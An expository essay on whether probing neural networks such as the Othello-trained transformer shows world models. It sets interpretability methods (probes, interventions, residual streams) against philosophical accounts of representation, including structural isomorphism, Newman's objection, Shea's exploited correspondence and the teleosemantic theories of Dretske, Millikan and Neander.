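# Shared structure in representation and the reliability of probing for world models

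## Representations, world states and probes

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, in most cases something outside the system. Neuroscientists hold that patterns of firing in a rat's brain stand for places in a maze, and cognitive scientists explain much of human reasoning by supposing that people carry stand-ins of this kind in their heads. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a state to play that part. One dispute concerns structure: whether the inner states must mirror the arrangement of the things they stand for, as the marks on a map mirror the streets, or whether a system with a quite different organisation could represent the same things. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who study artificial neural networks have met the same dispute in their own work. They find that they can predict some fact about the world from the numbers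 inside a trained network, and they conclude that the network represents that fact, or even that it has a world model, an inner stand-in for the state of a whole domain. (What more a world model needs is itself in dispute.)

Both camps still argue over the experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on transcripts of Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board in which players turn over a row of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Each transcript was only a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and the better-trained version failed about once in ten thousand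 tries. The researchers then built a second, much smaller program to identify black, white and empty squares using only the numbers inside the network partway through a game. The best version had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and also concluded that such models learn the layout of the board.

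The network may represent the board, since keeping track of the discs is the obvious way to play legally. But a program might be able to read the board out of the network even if the network doesn't use that information. If the network does represent the board, its states for D3 and D4 might be close to each other in some sense because the squares are neighbours, or they might be unrelated. The second program's success doesn't settle which, because it reads one square at a time.

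### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the vehicle and what it represents the content. If the word "red" is printed in blue ink, the vehicle is blue but stands for red. In the Othello network, the vehicle would be some pattern of numbers, and the content might be that D3 holds a black disc. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that people who study networks often use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the network's activity and sometimes a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. The question of whether representing requires shared structure can't be stated with one word for both, because it is about how the arrangement of the vehicles relates to the arrangement of the things they represent.

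A vehicle has to have some connection with what it represents, and the simplest candidate is covariation: the two vary together, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Information theory puts a number on this. Let H(X) be the entropy of X, which measures how surprising its values are on average, and let H(X|Y) be the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. The mutual information of X and Y is then

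I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when they are independent and positive otherwise. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes positive mutual information the first of four conditions that together suffice for representing, and notes that one reason it is not sufficient alone is that it is symmetrical. An Othello board carries exactly as much information about the network's activity as that activity carries about the board, but nobody thinks the discs represent the network.

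Covariation also cannot account for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The wearer's visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is, but its states carry as much information about position as anyone else's, because each position of the cup still produces a distinct state. Measuring that information therefore would not reveal the error.

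The same problem can arise for the Othello network. Suppose a certain pattern occurs whenever D3 is black, and also in a few strange endgames where D3 is white. A defender of pure covariation can deny that the network is wrong about D3 in those endgames, because the pattern covaries perfectly with a messier condition, "D3 is black or this is one of those endgames". Any apparent mistake can be explained away like this. To count it as a mistake, we need a reason to think the pattern represents D3 being black rather than the messier condition. One possible reason is that later stages of the network respond to the pattern by favouring moves that are legal only if D3 is black. Another is that the pattern survived training because it was useful when D3 was black. Fred Dretske, whose theory of information is summarised in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), looked to the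 period of learning. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so, given the state, is 1, which means that information can never be false. But he held that a state represents what it carried information about while the system was learning, so its later occurrences can be wrong.

Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that researchers should have to show that a state can misrepresent before calling it a representation. Yetman rejects this requirement because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one can lead to failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who keeps to the highways, and an accurate map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. This is a good argument against inferring error directly from failure at a task. It hardly shows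 that the possibility of error is optional, since the highway map gets most of the city wrong. The account in Chalmers (2025), *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, seems better. It holds that an adequate theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but that this condition does little to determine which content a given state has.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

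A transformer takes in its input as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a chatbot and single moves in the Othello network. Each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the Othello network), and passes through a stack of layers, eight in this case. A layer does two things. By a mechanism called attention it brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network inside the layer reworks the result. The layer adds the outcome to the vector it started from, without discarding that vector. Writing x⁽ˡ⁾ for the vector after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling,

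x⁽ˡ⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (what layer l computes from the vectors so far)

This running sum is called the residual stream. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so researchers can look for the same fact at several depths. After the last layer, a final step turns the sum into a score for each possible next token.

The network's activations at a given layer are the numbers it computes there for a given input. They change with the input, whereas the weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed while the network runs. So if anything in the Othello network stands for the current board position, it must be the activations. Engineers often call any vector of activations a "representation" of the input, regardless of what the network does with it. In that loose sense every network has representations, so whether the Othello network has them would not be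 in dispute.

### Probes and their scores

A probe is a predictor that researchers fit after a network has been trained, without changing the network's weights. It takes the network's activations as input and predicts a world state, meaning the facts the researcher wants to read out.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, a weighted sum. To predict a quantity such as a year or a latitude from activations x₁ to xₙ, it computes

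ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the weights w and the constant b are what the researcher fits. Geometrically the weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given vector lies. A square in Othello has three possible states, so the probe needs three weighted sums. Li and colleagues write it as

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here W holds the three sets of weights, 1,536 numbers for a vector of 512, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities that add up to one. Their nonlinear probe puts a step in between:

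p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The matrix W₂ mixes the activations into a set of intermediate values, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₁ takes weighted sums of the results. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. The ReLU lets the probe detect a condition such as "exactly one of these two activations is high", which no single weighted sum can capture.

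To fit a probe, a researcher collects many activation vectors, pairs each with the true world state, and has an optimiser adjust the probe's weights until its predictions match the true states as closely as possible. The true states are easy to obtain for Othello, because a short program can replay the moves and compute the board. Chalmers notes that obtaining them is much harder outside games and toy worlds, where someone has to know the facts before fitting can begin.

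A probe with thousands of weights may memorise the examples it is fitted on, so it should be scored on examples that were not used in the fitting. Li and colleagues fitted on 80 per cent of their data and tested on the remaining 20. They split the pairs of activations and square states at random and did not keep whole games together, so two nearly identical positions from one game could end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. This makes the test easier than one on entirely new games.

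For categories the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the probe gets right. It means little without a comparison. A "probe" that ignored the activations and always answered "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time on the Othello data. For quantities the usual score is R-squared, the share of variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The numerator is the sum of the squared errors of the probe's predictions ŷ, and the denominator is the same sum for a baseline that always predicts the average value ȳ. If a probe for the dates of historical events has a fifth of the baseline's total squared error, its R² is 0.8. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. On held-out examples, a bad probe can have a negative R².

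If a probe succeeds on held-out examples, that kind of probe can decode the world state from the activations. The kind of probe matters because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a sufficiently elaborate decoder could recover an object's identity from the output of the retina, long before the brain has put that information into an easily usable form. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in another format.

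### Interventions

Even an excellent probe score shows only a correlation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the network and the probe separately, and the probe's performance doesn't show whether the network uses the same information for its own predictions. To find out, researchers use interventions, in which they change the activations during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and observe the effect on the output.

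Goldstein and Levinstein give a simple example. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. A researcher could feed in a game that makes the square black, change the 1 to −1, and see which moves the network then favours. If they are the moves that would be legal with a white disc there, that is strong evidence that the network uses this number to keep track of the square. Li and colleagues ran a more complicated version of this test on the Othello network.

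To show that a vector represents something, an intervention on it must change the output in the way the supposed content would lead us to expect. Scrambling half the vector would also change the output, but would show only that the network needs its activations. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with frogs. A stroke might disrupt the way a frog snaps at prey without affecting anything that represents prey, while stimulating the right neurons might make it snap at a worm that is not there. Both affect the frog's behavior, but only the stimulation does so through what the neurons represent.

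### What makes a representation, and what shows one

The constitutive question of what makes a state a representation with a certain content is different from the evidential question of how anyone could tell that a network contains such a state. Similarly, a banknote is counterfeit because of where it came from. Its paper or its appearance under ultraviolet light may reveal this, but a perfect copy that passed every such test would still be counterfeit. Chalmers treats the two questions about representation separately, setting out theories of what gives states their contents before assessing probes and interventions as methods for finding such states.

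In practice, people come to treat a high probe score as what representing consists in, rather than as evidence of it. Baker and colleagues found a related gap when they polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024. Some researchers said they thought of representations as states a system uses, but published on a weaker notion, such as information in a usable form. Nobody reported publishing on a stronger notion than the one they thought in. The poll was small and informal, but this pattern is what one would expect if the evidence researchers can collect falls short of what they believe representing to be. Baker and colleagues doubt that the question of what representation is has a single answer in neuroscience, since different notions serve different research. Even if they are right, researchers who claim that a network represents something should say which notion they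 mean, because the evidence required depends on it.

If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the probe's 1.7 per cent error rate is nearly enough to show that the network represents the board. But by that standard the bare list of moves represents the board too, since the moves determine the board and so carry full information about it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the worry that a clever probe might recover the moves from the activations and then work out the board itself, using rules it learned in its own training. On the information view this would hardly matter, because the information was still there to recover. But if representing also requires use, the probe's score would not show that the network represents the board. Yetman's remaining conditions, for example, require that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables behaviour which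 holds up under small changes of circumstance, and that the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Under these conditions, a probe can do little more than show where to intervene. If content depends on what training selected a state for, the evidence must also include facts about training, which measuring the finished network's activations cannot supply by itself. And if the vehicles must mirror the relations among the squares, reading all sixty-four squares correctly leaves the main claim untested, because scoring each square separately does not compare the state for D3 with the state for D4.

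## What it is to share structure, and why that alone is not enough

A street map has the same structure as a town, although one is paper and the other is brick. Mathematicians treat a structure as a set of objects together with some relations among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes the most common version, in which the objects are placeholders and a relation is the collection of pairs it holds between (or triples, if it relates three things at a time). This definition leaves out what the relation is, such as "mother of" or "to the left of", and most of the problems with structural accounts of representation start with that omission.

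### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Imagine an island with four villages along a straight road, Ashby, Burnham, Corfe and Denton, each two kilometres from the next. A map of the island has four dots, a, b, c and d, each two centimetres from the next. Let V be the relation between two dots that are within three centimetres of each other, and H the relation between two villages that are within three kilometres of each other. An isomorphism is a function f that assigns every dot its own village, leaves no village out, and preserves the relation, so that for any dots x and y:

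V(x, y) if and only if H(f(x), f(y))

Pairing the dots with the villages in order meets this condition. Swapping the first two breaks it, because b is two centimetres from c but is now paired with Ashby, which is four kilometres from Corfe. Of the 24 ways to pair four dots with four villages, only two preserve the relation: the original order and its mirror image, which pairs a with Denton and d with Ashby. The isomorphism therefore doesn't settle which end of the map is which, so the map also needs a label or a compass arrow.

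A homomorphism also preserves relations, but it lets several objects share a partner. Suppose the map marks Corfe with a church and a station, printed side by side. Both symbols go with Corfe, and the relation survives because Corfe is within three kilometres of itself. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses this looser notion and calls a relation-preserving mapping from vehicles to things a structural correspondence. (Mathematicians often ask less of a homomorphism, only that H holds whenever V does. Shea's definition has the "if and only if".)

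The mapping can also run from the thing represented to the representation. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, considers a thermometer whose column rises in steps of one centimetre, from 0 to 100. It has 101 possible heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees, so no isomorphism is possible. A function from temperatures to heights loses resolution but can still preserve order, because a rise in temperature never lowers the column. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, thinks the literature has made too much of the difference between isomorphism and this weaker kind of mapping. A perspective drawing sends many points of a scene to one point on the paper, yet it clearly keeps some of the scene's form.

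### Second-order resemblance

On the island map, distance stands for distance. Shared structure can also link relations of different kinds. In work with Susan Chipman, the psychologist Roger Shepard championed the use of isomorphism in his field. He proposed that mind and world match through a second-order isomorphism, in which the relations among inner states have the same pattern as the relations among outer things but may be of a quite different kind. This doesn't require someone imagining a square to have a small square in the brain. A thermometer works the same way, since taller columns stand for hotter days although height is nothing like heat. The psychologist Stephen Palmer took up Shepard's idea in the 1970s in his general account of cognitive representation.

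Isaac describes the best-known evidence, an experiment in which Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings and asked whether they depicted the same three-dimensional object at different angles. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two views. Something in the viewers' heads was therefore related in time in a way that corresponded to how the views were related in space. The experiment established this without revealing what the inner states were, and the result doesn't require that anything in the head literally rotated.

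In a brain or an artificial network, an obvious candidate for the inner relation is the distance between two patterns of activity, where each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Shea discusses brain-scanning work by Charest and colleagues on how people judge the similarity of objects. These judgements vary from person to person, and the quirks in each person's judgements match the quirks in their neural distances. Shea takes this as a sign that people base the judgements on the distances. He adds that a brain could have such a similarity structure without using it.

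### What shared structure is supposed to explain

Swoyer argued in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991) that many seemingly unlike kinds of representation depend on a structure shared with their objects, and that this matters because people can then draw conclusions about an object by reasoning about its representation. For example, they can measure a distance on a map instead of walking it. A salt shaker may stand for Madagascar if someone declares that it does, but nobody will learn anything about Madagascar by studying the shaker.

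Robert Cummins devised a toy car that does something similar without a person to read the map. A pin in the car runs along a slit in a card and steers the wheels. Cogs on the rear axle pull the card through as the car moves. If the slit bends where the track bends, and the car starts in the right place, it reaches the end without touching or sensing the sides. Animals that plan seem to need something like this too, because a rat planning a route can't be responding to places it hasn't yet reached.

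Structure also allows errors of different sizes. An indicator (a state that represents by varying reliably with a condition, whatever its internal structure) is either right or wrong about whether the condition holds. But a map with one village a millimetre out of place is only slightly wrong, and one with two villages swapped is worse.

Philosophers who appeal to shared structure make different claims for it. Shea counts Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie among those who think the mere existence of a correspondence can ground content. O'Brien and Opie regard strict isomorphism as too strong a requirement. Artiga (2026) describes a view that gives more weight to use. On this view, a mechanism is a clear case of representation because it uses a structural correspondence, and this distinguishes it from a detector. He lists Paweł Gładziejewski, Marcin Miłkowski, Shea and Swoyer among its defenders.

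### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell argued that perceptual experience corresponds in structure to the external world, and that this structure is all we can know about the world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge. "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", he wrote, provided that there are enough of them. If we know that the world has structure W but not which relations give it that structure, we know only how many things it contains.

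The island shows why. We can number any four pebbles on a beach 1 to 4, and pair pebble 1 with Corfe, 2 with Ashby, 3 with Denton and 4 with Burnham. H holds between Ashby and Burnham, Burnham and Corfe, and Corfe and Denton. So we define V to hold between pebbles 2 and 4, 4 and 1, and 1 and 3, and between each pebble and itself, but in no other case. The pairing then satisfies the definition of an isomorphism exactly. Pebbles 2 and 4 may be fifty metres apart and have nothing in common, but that doesn't matter if a relation is just a collection of pairs.

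The trick works for any pairing and any H, because V can always be defined by the rule

V(x, y) holds exactly when H(f(x), f(y)) holds

and then the correspondence can't fail. Four objects make 16 ordered pairs, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, two-place relations on them, and for each of the 24 pairings exactly one of those relations matches H. On the map, where the relation between dots was fixed in advance, only two pairings passed. If the relation can be chosen afterwards, all 24 do. The pebbles also match the dominance order of four macaques, the example Shea uses, and anything else with four parts.

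Requiring real physical quantities, such as height, doesn't help much either. Maley imagines a thermometer that shows 0 degrees as a height of 12 centimetres, 1 degree as 44 and 2 degrees as 5. The mapping from temperature to height is still a homomorphism if we invent an ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5.

If sharing structure were enough for representing, the pebbles would represent the island, the macaques and many other things. The island would also represent the map, because isomorphism runs in both directions, and everything would represent itself, because everything is isomorphic to itself. Misrepresentation would be impossible, since a map that failed to match the island would simply not be a map of it. Mauricio Suárez concludes in *Scientific representation* (2003) that scientists often use isomorphism to represent things, but that it is never what makes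 something a representation. A scientist's purposes can settle what a model represents. A rat's brain has no scientist inside it to use a pattern of activity this way, so something about the rat itself must settle what the pattern represents.

### Natural relations, and relations that get used

One reply is to exclude invented relations. Russell, who admitted the force of Newman's point in a letter the same year, suggested a relation that people can perceive directly. David Lewis later answered a related argument of Hilary Putnam's by holding that only natural relations count, meaning those that mark real divisions in the world. Maley's more modest version requires, for a thermometer, that the ordinary order of heights match the ordinary order of temperatures, which rules out the scrambled order.

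Shea's repair relies on use. He argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism has to be used, and so has to be usable, before it can help to fix content. The book turns this into conditions. It starts from a system's task functions, which are roughly the outcomes that it brings about in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or its own survival has reinforced. A correspondence between a relation V on vehicles and a relation H on things is exploitable if

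1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and
2. H and the things it relates matter to the system, given its task functions.

"Systematically" means that processing treats V the same way whichever vehicles it holds between. For the correspondence to be exploited, it must also directly help explain how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and V. If it does, V holding between two vehicles represents that H holds between the two corresponding things.

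Shea's main example comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats use to find their way. Some neurons there, called place cells, each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, such as the top right corner of a box. On its own, a place cell is an indicator. A rat could use one to learn to press a lever in that corner without using any relation between cells. The cells aren't laid out in the brain like a map, but cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken or will take.

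Shea supposes, in line with the evidence he cites, that the rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence. If so, the conditions are met. The process that picks the route is sensitive to co-activation and treats it as one step of a journey, whichever pair of cells is involved. Co-activation corresponds to nearness, which matters to an animal returning to food, and this correspondence lets the rat reach the food efficiently from many starting points. Co-activation also corresponds to countless other relations among places, but most of them have no bearing on the rat's success. So the co-activation of two cells represents that two places are close together. If rats turn out to choose routes in some other way, the example fails, though the conditions could still be right.

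Shea mentions in passing that processing in the hippocampus isn't sensitive to the colour of the cell bodies. If, by luck, the place cells for nearer places were more alike in hue, their hues could match the layout of the box perfectly. A neuroscientist with a microscope could plan routes from the colours, but the rat could not, because nothing in its brain responds to them. The hues therefore fail the first condition and represent nothing for the rat. Similarity in hue and distance are both natural relations, so a theory that required only natural relations would have accepted the hues as a representation. Likewise, if the Othello network's states for D3 and D4 are close together, on Shea's account their closeness can represent something only if later processing responds to it.

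Real signals can fail the condition too. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, and some relation on the three calls matches this order. But a vervet responds to the call it hears without comparing it with the others, so no relation between the calls represents height.

Shea requires V to exist independently of how the system reacts to the vehicles. Otherwise, invented relations could count again, since two symbols would be related whenever the system reacted to them in related ways. The psychologist Randy Gallistel allows something like this when he counts written numerals as isomorphic to masses by way of an interpretive code. Shea objects that a simple look-up table, with a separate reaction stored for each symbol, would then qualify. Newman's objection would return,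 because the table could supply whatever relation was wanted.

Actual correspondences are rarely exact, and Shea doesn't require them to be. If a certain delay between two place cells corresponds to one centimetre and the places are slightly more than a centimetre apart, the correspondence holds approximately, which may be enough to explain a nearly optimal route. To find out which correspondence a system exploits, he suggests asking which one would most improve the system's success if it became more accurate. He applies this test to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, who trained people to adjust cartoon birds that varied in leg length and neck length. Neural distance matched similarity in both features together. This correspondence is the best candidate, because making it more accurate would have helped people more than a better match with leg length alone, and a better match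 with the size of the image would hardly have helped at all. Shea admits that the test won't always give a clear answer.

### Isaac's defence of isomorphism

Isaac doesn't think the triviality objection was ever as damaging as it looked. In his view, a claim of isomorphism means something only relative to relations that someone has already picked out. For example, the fractions don't have the same order as the whole numbers, because there is always another fraction between any two, but there is no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that did match, since there are equally many of both, but the question was about their usual order. Isaac finds the same mistake in Putnam's 1988 argument that any physical system carries out any simple computation. Putnam divided the system's history into stages and labelled them to fit the computation, so he had stipulated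 the match.

Scientists who look for an isomorphism can't settle the matter by defining a suitable relation. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats to find out what the neurons responded to in the visual scene. They tried light and dark spots without success. Then somebody pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a neuron fired. The neurons were responding to edges moving at particular angles, which Hubel and Wiesel had to discover by experiment.

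This defends the scientists convincingly, because it shows that a claim of shared structure can be substantial and can turn out false, as it does for 22 of the 24 pairings on the island. It doesn't settle whether sharing structure makes something a representation. For that, Isaac requires some reason to expect the correspondence, such as a mechanism that produces it, which is less than Shea requires. The layout of the primary visual cortex meets Isaac's requirement, because the wiring from the eye preserves the arrangement of points on the retina. But according to Shea, neuroscientists still debate whether later processing is sensitive to where in the cortex a neuron lies. If it isn't, the correspondence is real and has a known cause, but it does nothing for the animal, like the imagined hues.

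### Whether the correspondence explains anything

If use is what separates the place cells from the pebbles, perhaps only use matters. When two place cells are active together, the corresponding places are more likely to be close together. The rat may just rely on this correlation, in which case shared structure adds nothing. According to Maley's summary, Artiga argues that no plausible characterisation of structural representation supports the claims made for its special usefulness. Shapiro (2021) maintains that structural and indicator representations fare equally against the objections that structuralists raise to the indicator view. Astobiza, on the other hand, argues that Suárez's analysis of scientific representation can't be extended to the brain, because it denies that isomorphism has a necessary explanatory role.

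Shea agrees that in very many cases the relation between vehicles also carries correlational information, but he denies that exploiting a correspondence is the same as exploiting a correlation. When the eyes converge on an object, the difference between their two angles correlates with the object's distance, and the brain can use that difference to guide a reach. This relation between two vehicles represents the distance of a third thing, rather than a relation between the things the vehicles themselves represent, which are the directions of the eyes. Shea also imagines a correspondence with no correlation behind it. A cycle of neural activity that arose spontaneously might happen to match the stages in a plant's life, and a brain could then use it to work out how long each stage lasts. This is coherent, though an actual example would be more persuasive.

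A stronger argument comes from what the rat has to compute. Suppose that the delay between any two linked place cells is 10 milliseconds for every centimetre between their places. The sequence for a route of two 10-centimetre steps then takes 200 milliseconds, and the sequence for a direct route of 15 centimetres takes 150. The rat picks the quicker sequence and gets the shorter route. Now suppose that the link for the direct route runs at 20 milliseconds per centimetre instead. That sequence takes 300 milliseconds, and the rat chooses the longer route. Each delay still varies perfectly with its own distance, so no correlational information has been lost, but the delays no longer share the common scale that let the rat compare routes by adding them up. Even if a critic counts that scale as a further fact about correlations, it is a fact about how the whole set of delays matches the whole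 set of distances, which is what a structural correspondence is.

So the correspondence still explains something once exploitation is taken into account, at least in systems that compute with relations between their vehicles. Cummins's car shows how narrow that class can be. If the car had a sensor that constantly detected its position on the track, the pin could always be in the right place and the car could steer just as well, but by Shea's standard it would no longer be exploiting the match between distances along the card and distances along the track. The sensor-guided car might still represent its position, because Shea treats exploited correspondence as sufficient for content but not necessary, and accepts correlation as a second basis for it.

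## Accounts on which representations need not resemble what they represent

A car that senses where it is on a track may have an internal state that represents its position without resembling the track. Several philosophers have tried to explain what gives such a state its content, and most appeal to the state's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls these theories teleological. They usually define a thing's function as whatever evolution or learning favoured it for doing. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage stops it from doing so. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when food is near and still occur when there is none, so these theories allow for error.

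### Dretske and the function of indicating

Dretske came to hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. This puts no condition on what the state itself is like. Suppose two rats learn that a tone means food. In one rat, the neurons that come to control its approach to the feeder fire faster at the tone, while in the other they fall silent. Both states indicate the tone, and both came to control behaviour because they indicate it. So on Dretske's view both represent the tone, although they have little in common with each other and neither resembles a sound.

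Dretske worried about how to say which condition a state has the function of indicating. Certain ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen carry tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. In that case their magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection for one function was also selection for the other, so it doesn't settle which function the magnets have. In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature's states have a definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be what the state indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to deny content to innate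 senses, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Appealing to structure wouldn't settle what the bacteria's magnets represent. If the positions of the magnets correspond to the direction of the sediment, they correspond just as well to the direction of the magnetic field. *Structural and indicator representations* (Nirshberg and Shapiro, 2020) argues more generally that structural representations are no better than indicators at making content determinate.

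### Millikan and Neander on the frog

Ruth Millikan gives more weight to how a system uses a signal. On her account, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. When a beaver smacks its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when danger was near, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. In general, a representation's content is the condition that explains how the consumer's response did its job in the past cases that selection or learning drew on. If another colony warned of danger by whistling, and its members dived for the same reason, the whistle would have the same content as the splash.

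In a frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The signal between them occurs when something small, dark and moving comes into view. Snapping helped frogs to survive by feeding them, so for Millikan the signal represents food at that spot. Karen Neander disagreed, arguing that a sensory state represents what selection favoured the system for responding to. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value that no frog's visual system ever had, so on her theory the content is roughly that something small, dark and moving is there. The system also responds to the light reflected from the object, but only as a means of responding to the object, so Neander doesn't count the light as the content. A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet makes a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. Neander would also count it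 as an error if brain damage made the frog snap at an experimenter's hand.

Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal represents without mentioning the signal's form. One species could use a burst in a single cell and another a rhythm across a hundred cells, and both could represent the same thing. But Neander's theory does involve some resemblance, because her 2017 book adds a requirement of second-order similarity. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024) lists the book among works that use structural representation to explain content. If Neander's requirement is like Shepard's second-order isomorphism, it constrains how a set of states relate to one another but not what any individual state is like.

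### How much Millikan's isomorphism demands

Millikan holds that signals must be isomorphic with what they represent, so she may also seem out of place here. She has written that theories based on function explain only how representations can be false, and that they must "ride on more basic theories" of what representing is. In her own theory, the more basic relation is isomorphism. Shea (2013) concluded in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that this requirement plays no part in determining content.

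This account requires very little of a single signal. A splash belongs to a set of possible splashes that differ in time and place, and each corresponds to danger at its own time and place. Beyond this correspondence, the splash needs no parts that match parts of the danger.

A system of signals looks like a harder test. When a honeybee comes back from a source of nectar it dances for the other bees, and the angle of the dance to the vertical gives the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. If the dance turns by ten degrees, so does the direction it represents. Let I be the mapping from signals to contents, f a change to the signals and g a change to the contents. Millikan requires that, for any signal x,

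I(f(x)) = g(I(x))

In other words, changing a signal and then reading it gives the same result as reading it and then changing the content. But as long as no two signals share a content, there is always a g that works, because we can define it by

g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y)))

This is the trick that made four pebbles isomorphic with an island. Shea shows what it permits by imagining two codes in which the number of waggles in a dance gives the distance to the nectar:

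| Waggles | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code has no such rule. Each added waggle changes the distance, from 75 metres to 300, then to 60, 150 and 100. This is a very odd operation on distances, but it is a function, so it meets the requirement. If bees had always flown the distances in the right-hand column, and had found nectar there often enough, the dances would have represented those distances. Millikan accepts this, saying that the functions which define an isomorphism can be "as bizarre, as gruelike, as you please". So two different dances can carry the same content. One waggle in the regular code and two in the scrambled code both represent nectar at 300 metres.

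Shea concludes that Millikan gets the order of explanation backwards when she treats isomorphism as basic. The bees' past success picks out one mapping between dances and places, and the mere existence of that mapping explains nothing, since countless others exist too. On this reading, isomorphisms don't fix content, so the objection that they are too common to do so doesn't threaten her theory. This reading also means that her theory belongs with Dretske's after all.

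One advantage of the regular code is that it can give new signals a content. Suppose no bee has ever danced six waggles. If a single mechanism has been turning waggles into distances by the rule, a dance of six already means nectar at 50 metres, whereas in the scrambled code it means nothing. Millikan calls this productivity and treats it as on a par with the way we make new sentences out of old words. Shea points out that three waggles already mean there is nectar 100 metres away, whatever the angle of the dance, whereas the words "is tall" don't state anything until someone adds a name.

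Shea thinks the bees exploit only a correlation, even with the regular code. Bees with the scrambled code would find just as much nectar if the dancers were equally reliable. He contrasts this with his map of Oxford, on which he can measure several routes and take the shortest. If a printer shuffled the streets on the map and supplied a key, each mark would still stand for a street, but measuring routes on the paper would no longer show which was shortest.

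### Arbitrary symbols

Words are the most familiar representations that don't resemble what they represent. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor defended, thinking consists of operations on inner symbols that combine much as words do in sentences. The symbol for dogs needn't resemble a dog, and two thinkers could use different symbols for dogs, just as English and French have different words for them.

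Something else then has to connect the symbol with dogs. The simplest suggestion is that a symbol represents whatever always causes it, but then no use of the symbol could be a mistake, which is also the problem with pure covariation. David Papineau's theory avoids this by starting from desires. On his account, a belief represents, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire behind them. If a belief and a desire for food together make someone go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, and any symbol that played the same role would have the same content. One difficulty is that nobody goes to the fridge because of a single belief. They must also have beliefs about where it is, for example, so Papineau has to assign conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then work out what each belief contributes.

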